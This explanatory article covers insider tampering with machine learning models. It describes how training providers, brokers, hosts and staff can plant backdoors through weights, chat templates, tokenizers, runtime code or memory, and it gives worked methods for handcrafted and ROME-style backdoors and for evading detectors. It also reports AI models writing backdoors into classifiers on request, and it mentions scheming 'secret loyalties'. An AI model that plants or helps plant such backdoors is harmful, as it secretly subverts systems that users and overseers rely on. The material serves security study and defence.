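# Insider tampering in the machine learning supply chain: brokers, hosting platforms and staff who can change a model

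## Who can change a model on its way to the user

Insider tampering in the machine learning supply chain is the unauthorised alteration of a trained model, or of the software that runs it, by someone whose role gives them write access. The insider may be an employee, a supplier, or a software agent working with an employee's permissions. The problem exists because a model usually passes through several organisations before anyone uses it, and most of them can change it. *Model Manipulation*, a short reference page from the American research organisation RAND, lists insiders as one route to a manipulated model, along with compromised suppliers, stolen credentials and tampering during packaging. It rates such attacks as moderately difficult, and says they have become easier with the growth of open model repositories and the lack of ways to verify a model's origin.

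### From the training job to the screen

A developer who intends to publish a language model might gather text and rent computing power from a company that trains or runs models for customers on its own machines, an arrangement called machine learning as a service (MLaaS). The training job saves checkpoints as it runs, which are files of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then uploads the last checkpoint to a public repository such as Hugging Face. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), an Intel Labs proposal for tracking models through this process, points out that later work takes its inputs from such repositories, so an altered file can carry the alteration into whatever people build on it.

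Many users never run the checkpoint that the developer published. Developers typically release weights at full numerical precision, and other people then quantise them, storing each number less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Anyone who makes such a copy is a broker, meaning a party that passes on a model it did not train. The dominant format for these copies is GGUF. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files across roughly 180,000 repositories in April 2026.

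A company then downloads the converted copy and loads it on an inference server, the program that holds the model in memory and answers requests. It may run the server itself or pay a host, which stores or runs models for others. An application adds its own instructions, connects the model to tools such as a code editor, and shows the user the reply. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, observes that a model can be downloaded, connected to tools and deployed without anyone screening how its weights behave. The model can also be changed as it passes between these parties. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models as they load, assumes that someone could tamper with a model in transit, at the repository or on the user's own disk, up to the moment the file enters the memory of the graphics processor (GPU).

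Closed models take a shorter route to the user because nobody outside the developer downloads the checkpoint. Anyone with access to the training job or the server can still change the model, as can the staff who deploy it and sometimes a reseller.

### Theft, sabotage and subversion

Information security separates confidentiality (keeping things secret) from integrity (keeping them unaltered). Copying a model's weights breaches confidentiality but leaves the model that customers use unchanged. Tampering breaches integrity, even if nothing has leaked. RAND's page puts both under one heading and counts a stolen model as a manipulated one, which blurs a practical difference. A thief needs read access, while a tamperer needs write access, so a control on copying files out of a building doesn't stop an authorised person from editing them inside it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues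 that integrity has received much less attention. RAND has published a detailed framework for protecting weights against theft, but the paper finds no equivalent for tampering.

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by its purpose. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to catch it. Subversion makes the model advance someone else's interests, and can do so without changing its test scores. A subverted model might show a steady political bias, which evaluators can find by asking repeatedly about sensitive topics. It might also contain a backdoor, or have a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed tendency to advance a particular actor's interests across many situations without needing a specific trigger. Banerjee and Aarne regard sophisticated, scheming secret loyalties as the most serious long-term threat, but judge that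 current models lack the abilities these would require. Most of the experimental evidence on subversion therefore concerns backdoors.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a phrase in a prompt or a mark on an image. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) use two measures to evaluate backdoors in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of test inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen answer. If F is the tampered model, x an input with correct answer z, and Δ the trigger, the attacker wants F(x) = z and F(x + Δ) = t for nearly every x, where t is the chosen answer and is the same for every input.

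Suppose a model that classifies handwritten digits has 99.0% accuracy on ordinary test images. Someone retrains it to label any image with a small white square in the corner as a seven. Its accuracy on the ordinary images, called clean accuracy, falls only to 98.9%. When the attacker adds the square to 1,000 images of other digits, the model labels 995 of them as sevens, an attack success rate of 99.5%. These numbers are invented, but Gao and colleagues report similar results for BadNets, an early demonstration on digit images, in which the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. A customer who tests only ordinary images would see 98.9% accuracy and have no reason to suspect tampering.

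### The parts that someone can alter

The weights are only one place to put such behaviour. A running model depends on at least seven things that a person with the right access can change:

- Weights: the learned numbers, including those in an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a base model without editing it.
- Architecture, or computation graph: the arrangement of operations through which an input passes.
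- Tokenizer: the vocabulary and rules that turn text into the numbered units a model processes, and turn its output back into text.
- Chat template: a short program, often packaged with the weights, that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training.
- System prompt: standing instructions that the operator places before the user's text.
- Runtime software: the libraries, loading scripts, compilers and server programs that execute the model.
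- Memory: the chips that hold the weights while the model runs.

Someone can tamper with a model by changing very few of its weights. Tanveer altered fewer than six thousand of the 2.78 billion parameters in Phi-2 (about 0.0002%). The model then produced a chosen marker in response to a trigger.

Changes to the architecture are larger, but they last. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) introduced the idea of an extra branch in the model's graph that does nothing until a trigger appears. Retraining leaves the branch in place because it does not depend on particular weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a test in which researchers wiped all the weights of two backdoored image classifiers and retrained them on clean data. The architectural backdoor still worked on 96.2% of triggered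 inputs, while a BadNets-type backdoor, which was stored in the weights, worked on less than 2%. In a user study by the same researchers, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an injected branch. A compiler or file converter can also add a branch after training, in which case the developer's source code would show no sign of it.

An attacker can tamper with the tokenizer or the chat template, which are both outside the model, without knowing the model's internals. In *tokenizer tampering*, a post from the security company HiddenLayer, replacing a single string in the vocabulary changed both the text of replies and the commands that a model sent to its tools. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, warns that anyone who can write to the tokenizer file can make a model process "deny" as "allow". Chat templates run at every request, before the user's words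 reach the model. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to templates, which can run to hundreds of lines, to insert hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appeared. System prompts affect the model in a similar way, but changing one requires control of the deployment. Banerjee and Aarne add that a swapped system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor that someone had already placed in the weights.

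Runtime software has many entry points because it consists largely of third-party packages. *(A)iSpy* (2026) considers an add-on that a developer installs to make a model run faster and that registers itself as part of the program that runs the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack in which a benign model is re-uploaded unchanged but with altered wrapper code, which passes inputs to the model and returns its results.

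Unlike the other routes, an attack on memory may not need permission to write to the model. Rowhammer is a fault in which rapid, repeated access to one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows, so a program that shares a machine with the model may be able to change its weights. *GPUHammer* (2025) showed this on an NVIDIA GPU, where flipping one bit in the part of a weight that sets its scale cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. *ROBBIN* (2026) and *BridgeHammer* (2026) pursue the harder goal of flipping bits to create a backdoor while keeping accuracy on clean inputs near its original level. These attacks never change the file on disk, so a check of that file would pass.

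### What each party can reach

A party's place in the chain determines how many of the items on this list it can change and what evidence it leaves. One common piece of evidence is a digest, a short value that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file changes.

| Party | Can read | Can write | Trace of a change | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training provider | Training data, code and checkpoints on its machines | The same, while the job runs | Training logs and loss records, often in the provider's own hands | The developer, by auditing the run or testing the result |
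| Broker | Everything in the published files | Weights, graph, tokenizer, template and metadata of its own copy | A digest unlike the original's, though an honest conversion changes it too | Anyone who compares the copy with the original, part by part |
| Host | Stored files; also customers' requests if it runs the model | Stored files, the model it serves, runtime software | A digest mismatch for downloads; internal logs for a served model | A downloader with the publisher's digest; a customer of the served model sees only outputs |
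| Deployment staff | The production checkpoint, system prompt and logs | Which checkpoint runs, the system prompt, runtime settings | Approval records, version history, access logs | Colleagues who review changes; users, if the behaviour is visible |

*Atlas*, by Spoczynski and colleagues, is designed to counter threats that include malicious insiders at training providers and repositories. A provider could poison the data while preparing it, and a repository could present a model with another model's signature. The two could also collude. A provider's motive may simply be to save money by skipping expensive training steps.

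The broker has the least access of anyone in the table, and Fogel and colleagues argue that it also needs the least. It sees no training data and controls no server. It only has to publish a file that people will download, and those people treat a high download count as a sign of safety. A digest on the download page is little help. As Tanveer notes, a checksum that comes with a malicious file does not show that the file behaves well; the digest has to come from someone the user has reason to trust. An outsider can also use a trusted party's account. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) distinguishes a developer who uploads harmful code on purpose from a maintainer whose stolen credentials let someone else publish under a reputable name. To the person downloading the model, the second case looks like a normal update.

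For staff, the weak point is that the person who changes a model may also control the record of the change. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to approve each deployment and someone independent to verify that the running model matches the approved checkpoint. They worry about engineers, who have hands-on access to weights and data without much visibility, and about executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A misaligned software agent inside the company would have the same direct access as an employee. The known cases at ByteDance and at xAI, which involved xAI's chatbot Grok, depended on this kind of internal access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state intelligence service.

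### The six attack surfaces, and what outsiders lack

Gao and colleagues sorted backdoor attacks in 2020 by the point at which the attacker gets in, and arrived at six surfaces:

- Code poisoning: the attacker compromises the shared software on which people build models.
- Outsourcing: a malicious provider controls the training.
- Pretrained: someone publishes a backdoored model, or alters a popular one and redistributes it.
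- Data collection: the attacker plants examples where a developer will gather them.
- Collaborative learning: many participants train a model jointly and some of them submit poisoned data or updates.
- Post-deployment: the attacker changes the weights after the model has gone into service, for instance through Rowhammer.

This scheme covers training providers and brokers well, but not staff. Its post-deployment surface includes faults that another program induces in memory, but barely covers an employee who replaces the checkpoint on a production server or rewrites a system prompt. It also omits chat templates. A later official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) from the US standards institute NIST, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, it gives supply chain attacks a separate category for generative models.

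Data collection is the stage most open to complete outsiders, but it gives them little control. Someone who plants text on public websites cannot know whether it will survive the developer's filters, enter the training run or have the intended effect. Such an attack can still work. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. But an insider faces far fewer unknowns. After the main training, developers refine a model on mostly private data, and a person with access to that stage can study the filters and write examples to pass them. A person with access to the finished checkpoint can instead prepare a poisoned model elsewhere, test it without time pressure and replace the real one with it.

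Banerjee and Aarne take such swaps seriously, but they rank direct edits to the weights below data poisoning because they consider these edits easy to spot. Zeroed weights are visible, and random noise makes the model's error jump compared with logged checkpoints. Their reasoning is right for crude edits but much less convincing for an edit tuned to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. Tanveer's altered Phi-2 agreed with the original on the most likely next token at every position tested, though the test covered only eight prompts. Comparing the two sets of weights did reveal a large outlier, but that comparison requires an unaltered copy, which the customer of a hosted model usually does not have.

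## Changing a model's behaviour by editing its weights

A checkpoint is a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who can write to the file can change them. Developers normally find the right weights by training, because nobody can work out by hand which ones will make a model recognise faces or write paragraphs. A backdoor is much simpler to add because the attacker already knows which input should activate it and which output should follow. Without the training data or a new training run, they can calculate suitable weights, or find them with a few minutes of computing, and write them into a model that someone else has trained.

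### A one-neuron backdoor

A neural network consists of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts a threshold. If the answer is positive, the neuron outputs it; otherwise it outputs zero. As a formula, the output is ReLU(w·x − b), where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights, b the threshold, and ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0.

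The invented digit classifier from earlier answers "seven" whenever a white square appears in the corner of an image. The square covers four pixels, and each pixel has the value 0 if it is black and 1 if it is white. The attacker takes one existing neuron, sets its weights to 1 for those four pixels and 0 for all others, and sets b to 3.5. They then connect the neuron to the model's score for "seven" with a weight of 40.

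| Corner of the image | w·x | Neuron's output | Added to the score for "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pen stroke across two pixels | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pen stroke across three pixels | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| White square | 4 | 0.5 | 20 |

The classifier gives the answer with the highest score. If an image of a two scores 9 for "two" and 1 for "seven", adding the square to the image makes the neuron raise the "seven" score to 21, so the classifier answers "seven". The neuron adds nothing to the score when the square is absent.

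Clean accuracy can still fall a little, because the neuron had some role before the attacker overwrote it and a few ordinary images may have a white corner. Suppose the original model gets 9,900 of 10,000 test images right. Seven of those correct answers depended on the neuron's old role, and another three were for images with white corners. The tampered model gets 9,890 right, so its accuracy falls from 99.0% to 98.9%. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of ordinary inputs that activate the neuron plus the share whose answers depended on its old role. In a network with thousands of neurons, both shares can be tiny.

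Lowering the threshold b makes the backdoor more reliable but also easier to trigger by accident. With b at 3.5, a slightly dim square whose pixels have the value 0.85 gives only 3.4, and the backdoor fails. With b at 2.5, the dim square works, but a pen stroke across three pixels also activates the neuron.

Changing a few parameters can be enough to add a backdoor to a model. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the weights of a trained digit classifier, with written instructions to add a backdoor triggered by a white patch in the corner of an image. GPT-6 Astra changed six parameters. The classifier then labelled all 2,250 test images with the patch as zeros, the attacker's chosen answer, and its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 94.99%.

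Larger networks are harder to tamper with because the trigger's signal has to persist through many layers of calculation and the attacker has to find neurons that the model can work without.

### Handcrafted backdoors

*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2021) showed how to do both in image classifiers. Earlier attackers had mostly relied on poisoning, or tampering with the training data or training code so that the model learns the backdoor. The attacker in this paper instead has the finished model and knows its architecture and weights, as a training provider would, and also has a small set of images similar to the ones the model will process in use. Single neurons can compute "and", "or" and "not", so in principle an attacker could build any rule from them.

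The attacker first switches off neurons one at a time to find those that the model barely uses, and there are usually many. In convolutional networks, which scan an image with small pattern detectors called filters, Hong and colleagues found that they could manipulate about 90% of the filters individually while losing less than 5% of accuracy. Some of the spare neurons already respond slightly differently when the trigger is present. The attacker strengthens the weights leading into these neurons until ordinary and triggered images produce clearly separate responses, repeats this through the layers, and connects the last neurons to the chosen answer. The attacker can also overwrite a few filters with the trigger's pattern. For the deeper networks, Hong and colleagues also adjusted the trigger to suit the model.

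They tested the method on four datasets (handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs of objects, and faces) and four network architectures. Every backdoored model they report had an attack success rate of at least 96%, and its accuracy was no more than about three percentage points below the original's. On the face recognition model, the attack worked on 99% of triggered images and accuracy did not fall. These figures leave out some combinations of trigger and network in which neither handcrafting nor poisoning worked, so an attacker could choose a trigger that succeeds less than 96% of the time. The edits took a few minutes on the simpler networks and about an hour on the largest. In one comparison, handcrafting succeeded every time with 50 sample images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a similar result.

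The researchers then tried to get past existing defences. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detection method, searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model give the same answer to nearly every image, since an unusually small one suggests a backdoor. On digit classifiers with a checkerboard trigger larger than 12 by 12 pixels, it flagged the handcrafted models at most 10% of the time, and the attack still worked on more than 98% of triggered images. But a patch of that size is conspicuous, covering about 18% of a digit image. An 8-by-8 trigger escaped detection completely when the researchers accepted a success rate of 93%. With a 4-by-4 trigger, avoiding detection reduced the success rate by 46%.

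Hong and colleagues also kept the new weights within the range of the old ones. They found that simple statistics on the weights did not reliably identify the tampered models. Adding random noise to the weights, or clipping extreme values, left the backdoors more than 98% effective.

They conclude that no automated defence will find every handcrafted backdoor, and compare the task to searching a compiled program for arbitrary malicious code. An attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it, and has millions or billions of weights to adjust. This argument concerns the most careful attacker possible and does not show that a typical edit is hard to find. Several of the later edits to language models were conspicuous to anyone who could compare the weights with the original.

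### Replacing a narrow slice of a network

A storage administrator may be able to overwrite a checkpoint without being able to run it or study its neurons. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that such a person could carry out. The attack requires the model's architecture and a small number of unlabelled images, but not the values of the weights.

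The attacker trains a very narrow network elsewhere, often only one channel wide, with the same number of layers as the target up to its final output. Its only job is to recognise the trigger. If g(x) is its output for an ordinary image x, and g(x + Δ) its output for the same image with the trigger, training minimises the average of

g(x)² + λ(g(x + Δ) − a)²

where a is a large number such as 20 and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The result is a longer version of the toy neuron, with an output near zero for ordinary images and near a for triggered ones. The attacker then writes this narrow network over any equally narrow slice of the real model. They set the connections between the slice and the rest of the model to zero, so that neither disturbs the other, and connect the output of the slice to the chosen answer.

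Because the attacker doesn't look at the existing weights, the same replacement works on any model with that architecture. Qi and colleagues tested this by training ten models of each type on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and adding a backdoor to each. They also made ten attempts on each of three published models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. The table gives the median results.

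| Dataset and architecture | Attack success | Fall in clean accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The attack almost always works, but how much it reduces accuracy depends on the network's width. In VGG-16, a wide network, the slice accounts for less than 0.05% of the model's capacity. MobileNet-V2, a compact network designed for phones, has much less spare capacity. Any routine accuracy test would reveal a fall of nine or thirteen points, so an attacker who doesn't know the weights risks detection. Hong and colleagues avoided most of the accuracy loss by checking which neurons the model could do without.

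Qi and colleagues also trained the narrow network on artificially rotated, resized and brightened triggers. The backdoors then responded to printed triggers in photographs, including one on a T-shirt and one seen through a beer glass. In another demonstration, on Windows and Linux, malicious software swapped in the narrow network as a program loaded the model, which left the file on disk unchanged.

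They report that the attack resisted Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning, a defence that deletes inactive parts of a network and then retrains it. Some methods that screen each input as it arrives, such as STRIP, could catch a fixed patch, but they slowed the model down, reduced its accuracy somewhat, and did much worse against more complex triggers.

### Editing language models

Attackers can tamper with language models in a different way, using methods researchers had already developed to change individual facts in them. ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, locates the middle layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact, and edits one of their weight matrices. It is intended for corrections, such as updating the name of an office-holder.

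A weight matrix W turns an incoming vector k into an outgoing vector Wk. Suppose k represents the subject of the fact and v is the output that the editor wants instead. In simplified form, the edited matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. Multiplying it by any vector at right angles to k gives the same result as before the edit, because the added part comes to zero. Unlike the toy neuron, this edit has no threshold, so a vector that partly overlaps with k gets a proportional share of the change (a tenth for an overlap of a tenth). ROME's full formula reduces this side effect for vectors that occur often.

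The editor needs full access to the weights and must run the model on a few prompts to find k, but doesn't need its training data. An attacker can turn the method into a backdoor by making k represent a trigger. BadEdit, by Yanzhou Li and colleagues (2024), introduced this approach after the PoisonGPT demonstration had used ROME-style editing to plant a false fact in a public model. Some later methods link the trigger to a general tendency, such as complying with harmful requests the model would normally refuse.

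Tanveer built a small BadEdit-type backdoor in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to test whether it was visible in the weights. The model produced the chosen output, but comparison with the original weights showed that the change in the most altered row of the matrix was almost 17 standard deviations above the average. All of the change lay in a single direction, as the formula above implies. Tanveer also made an edit imitating SteerEdit, a 2026 method designed to leave the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs nearly unchanged. The edit did this, but its largest outlier was 32 standard deviations from the average. These were single reconstructions rather than full replications, but they suggest that limiting an edit's effect on behaviour does not make it less visible in the weights.

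Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) report in *Lazare, veni foras* that ROME-style edits also become less precise as the required output gets longer. This matters for AI agents, language models that operate software by writing commands, because a command with one wrong character may do nothing. Their method, Lazarus, sets the output token by token (a token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often part of a word). Their threat model covers both strangers who publish altered checkpoints and employees who can change a company's weights before release.

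Lazarus uses dormant neurons, which are neurons that the attacker can switch off with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. It assigns one neuron in the last feed-forward layer to each token of the planted command. The first neuron fires when the trigger is present and raises the score of the first token. The second fires when the trigger and the first token are both present, and so on until the command is complete. The neurons in these models have a smoother threshold than ReLU. A neuron's activity for an internal state h is

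a(h) = silu(g·h) × (u·h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and g and u are two sets of weights. For z = 10 the silu function gives almost exactly 10, and for z = −10 it gives about −0.0005, so an attacker can make such a neuron nearly silent on ordinary text.

Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on the side effects, with the same two parts as in the toy example. Let κ be the average change in the model's predictions when the chosen neurons are switched off, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The backdoor shifts the next-token probabilities by at most √(κ/2) + ε on average, where ε is the leftover activity of the new neurons, which the attacker can make as small as they like. If κ is 0.0002, the first term is one percentage point. The proof assumes that the model's internal state clearly separates triggered from ordinary text,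 and it covers only the ordinary text that the attacker used to design the edit.

Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the layer's more than 12,000 neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for operating a computer terminal. They used 23 example sessions, seven of which contained the trigger. The edited model predicted the full planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of those without the trigger. The attack was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, one of two larger models they describe in the paper's summary as equally vulnerable. It succeeded 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% of the time with about 2,400.

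The tampered Qwen model did slightly worse on ordinary tests. It completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, compared with 41 for the original, and lost a few points on some mathematics tests. Each terminal task was attempted only once, so the difference of four could be chance, and a customer would have trouble telling it from normal variation.

These success rates come from recorded sessions. At each step the researchers gave the model the correct text so far and checked whether it predicted the next token of the command, which in the main tests only printed a harmless message. This is an easier test than having the model produce the command while working freely. Agent programs also expect commands in different formats. One edit, trained on several formats, produced the exact command 75% of the time for one program, 26% for another, and 40% for a third whose format was not in the training.

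Coding assistants have lowered the skill that such work requires. Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with finding the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026. Wang and colleagues had language models make the whole edit. The editing model received the weights and a written description of the backdoor, but could not run the target model, see examples of its task or calculate how changes would affect its output.

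All five language models tested succeeded on the small digit classifier, and four succeeded on ResNet-18, a larger image classifier. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on a small Qwen language model that sorted news articles by topic. It changed 0.02% of the weights. Adding one word to the end of an article then made the Qwen model label it as sport every time, while accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%. Poisoned training achieved the same success rate but altered nearly every weight.

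The image results also show that a smaller edit is not necessarily stealthier. Among the successful edits to ResNet-18, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest weights, and accuracy fell from 92% to 69%. GPT-6 Astra changed almost three times as many weights, but its edit lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues had no complete record of the attempts, so their results show that such edits are possible but not how often a request for one would succeed. All three targets were small classifiers, and each had a single trigger.

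### Eighteen models, with mixed results

Tanveer's study of weight editing, which introduces the Neural Sentinel toolkit, covers the widest range of models, with 18 checkpoints across 14 architecture families, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma-4 (31 billion). The method calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the chance of a chosen output, slightly adjusts the most influential row of weights, and repeats. Unlike ordinary training, it changes very little of the model and needs only a target text and a small set of reference prompts.

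The edit to Microsoft's Phi-2 mentioned earlier planted a short marker word by changing about 0.0002% of the parameters. It took 300 steps, or 332 seconds on a single consumer graphics card. Random changes and a reinforcement learning search both failed to produce the marker in 500 steps, so the edit's success depended on how the changes were calculated.

Tanveer's method worked less well on other models. At the standard edit size, eight of the 18 checkpoints produced the exact marker in the main runs. OLMo-2 and gpt-oss-20b did so only after Tanveer doubled the edit size. Gemma-2 failed with one trigger and succeeded with three others. The remaining seven never produced the marker, although some of those runs were incomplete or used a different target. Tanveer ran most configurations only once, so the results provide little evidence of how often the method would succeed. A model that resists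 this method may still be vulnerable to another. Zeng and colleagues, for example, used Lazarus to add a backdoor to Gemma-4-31B, which had resisted Tanveer's method.

Successful edits were rarely stealthy. Tanveer compared six pairs of original and edited models on eight fixed prompts, and counted an edit as low-drift if the KL divergence stayed below 0.01 on every prompt. Only Phi-2 passed, with an average divergence of 0.000015. Phi-4-mini also produced the marker, but the edit severely damaged the model, raising its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 33 to almost 10,900. The edited Llama-3.2-3B's most likely next token differed from the original's at one position in eight.

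Even for Phi-2, the evidence of stealth is weak. The test checked only the next token, not complete answers, and included no standard benchmarks or unfamiliar subjects. A host that served the edited model to thousands of customers would expose it to far more varied inputs than the test did.

The marker was also harmless. Tanveer tried to make ten of the models write a complete tool request, which is text asking an application to do something such as open a program. This worked on GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. It failed on Phi-2, the model with the tiny, low-drift edit, after 10,000 steps and 67 minutes, so the more dangerous output came only from other models.

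A model's tool request has no effect until the application recognises it, checks whether the model has permission, and runs it. Tanveer measured only the text the model wrote. An agent that asks its user before running commands could stop the attack, while one with unrestricted terminal access might run the command at once. Zeng and colleagues argue that the possible damage depends on the agent's permissions rather than the number of edited neurons, because one short command can download and run a much longer program.

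Tanveer also tried to hide the edits from anyone comparing the weights with the original, by limiting how far any row could stand out or by spreading the changes over more rows. None of the nine completed attempts inserted the target text, although unrestricted edits had worked on the models used in eight of them. Hong and colleagues had argued that an attacker can adapt to any known defence. Tanveer's failures show that adapting can be difficult, but they don't refute that claim, since another method or a longer search might have succeeded.

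### What breaks an edit

People often change a model after downloading it, and any of those changes can accidentally damage a backdoor. The effect depends on how the attacker built the backdoor.

Fine-tuning, or further training on new data, adjusts each weight according to its effect on the model's errors. The toy neuron outputs zero on ordinary images and would still do so after a small change to its weights, so fine-tuning on those images leaves the weights unchanged. Hong and colleagues used this deliberately, setting the thresholds of their altered neurons so that ordinary images produced almost no activity. They call this a guard bias. After five rounds of fine-tuning, the success rate of their backdoors had fallen by at most about 11%, compared with up to 16% for poisoned models. Fine-tuning sometimes restored accuracy lost in the edit, which made the tampered model look better. They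 accept that enough fine-tuning would remove any backdoor, since that would amount to retraining the model.

Pruning deletes parts of a network that contribute little, usually to make it faster. Neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs are likely to be deleted, so the inactivity that protects a backdoor from fine-tuning can expose it to pruning. Hong and colleagues avoided filters with low activity for this reason, and their attacks still worked at least 81% of the time after fine-pruning. In the language models Tanveer edited, the Phi-2 backdoor survived the removal of 1% of the rows in the selected weights but not 5%, while the Llama-3.2-3B backdoor failed at 1%. Lazarus relies on dormant neurons and so should be vulnerable, but Zeng and colleagues caution that a given pruning rule may not remove a neuron just because it has little effect on ordinary predictions.

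Quantisation can round away small edits. In the simple 4-bit scheme that Tanveer used, the gap between permitted values is one seventh of the largest weight in the matrix. If that weight is 0.7, every other weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1, so an edit that changes a weight from 0.01 to 0.04 is lost because both values round to 0. With 8 bits, the gap is about 0.0055 and the edit is approximately preserved.

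Tanveer ran this test on the three edited models that had a working trigger: Phi-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-4-mini. None produced the exact target after rounding to either 4 or 8 bits, though Phi-2 came close at 8. The test simulated quantisation by rounding the weights and then storing them at higher precision again. It did not cover the formats that people usually download, or an attacker who had planned for quantisation. A broker who makes the quantised copy can check the backdoor after converting the file, so rounding poses little risk to the attack.

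Changing the runtime can stop a backdoor from working even when the weights stay the same. The trigger reaches the model as a sequence of tokens inside a chat template, and a new tokenizer, template or inference server may alter that sequence. Tanveer found that trigger behaviour varied when the same models ran in different software. Someone testing a model in one setup could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the customer's.

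## Brokers who re-upload, convert or resell models

People get models from brokers because the developer's release often doesn't suit them. The full-precision checkpoint may be too large for their computer, the developer may not sell access in their country, or the official price may be too high. Volunteers produce many of the smaller copies. According to Fogel and colleagues, GGUF files make up about 89.5% of the quantised models on Hugging Face.

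Other brokers sell access through an application programming interface (API), the connection by which a program sends requests to a hosted model. What a broker can change depends on the service it offers:

| Broker | Why people use it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Re-uploader | A convenient copy or a modified version | Any part of the copied files |
| Converter | A smaller file, or a format their software can load | The rounding of the weights, the chat template, the tokenizer, the computation graph |
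| API reseller | Lower prices, or access from a blocked region | Which model answers, and with what settings and hidden instructions |
| API router | One account for several providers, and a fallback if one fails | Every request and reply, including commands meant for an agent |

### Copies under a trusted name

In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". *PoisonGPT*, the company's own account, describes a hypothetical teacher who builds a chatbot on the model. A student who asks about the moon landing gets the false answer, but another question gets a correct one. A press report in the AI Incident Database notes that the model's page said it was not the real EleutherAI and was only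 for research. The page did not mention the planted falsehood.

PoisonGPT showed that an altered model could be hosted on a public platform under a name nearly identical to a trusted one, but it did not measure how many people would be deceived by it. A Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that models need more scrutiny and suggested safer file formats, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. A safer format would not have stopped this attack, because the false answer came from the weights and the file needed no malicious code.

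Model namespace reuse is harder to notice than a misspelt name because the attacker uses the correct name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Hugging Face let anyone register the name of a publisher that had deleted its account. Programs usually request a model by publisher and model name, so anyone who recreates both can supply a different file to every program that still requests the original model.

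If the publisher deletes its account without transferring the model to another account, the model disappears for a while and users may notice the error. After a transfer, they see no error because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nobody needs to update their code. If the old publisher later deletes its account and an attacker registers the name, the redirect stops working and the same requests fetch the attacker's file.

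The problem also reached companies that list Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. Unit 42 searched Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry for models whose publishers no longer existed, and found several on each. For each platform, it registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to Unit 42's computers. When the platform deployed the model, Unit 42 gained access to the environment running it. Google had marked the models in its catalogue as verified for deployment. Unit 42 also found vulnerable entries on Kaggle, a Google-owned data science site, and in thousands of open-source projects.

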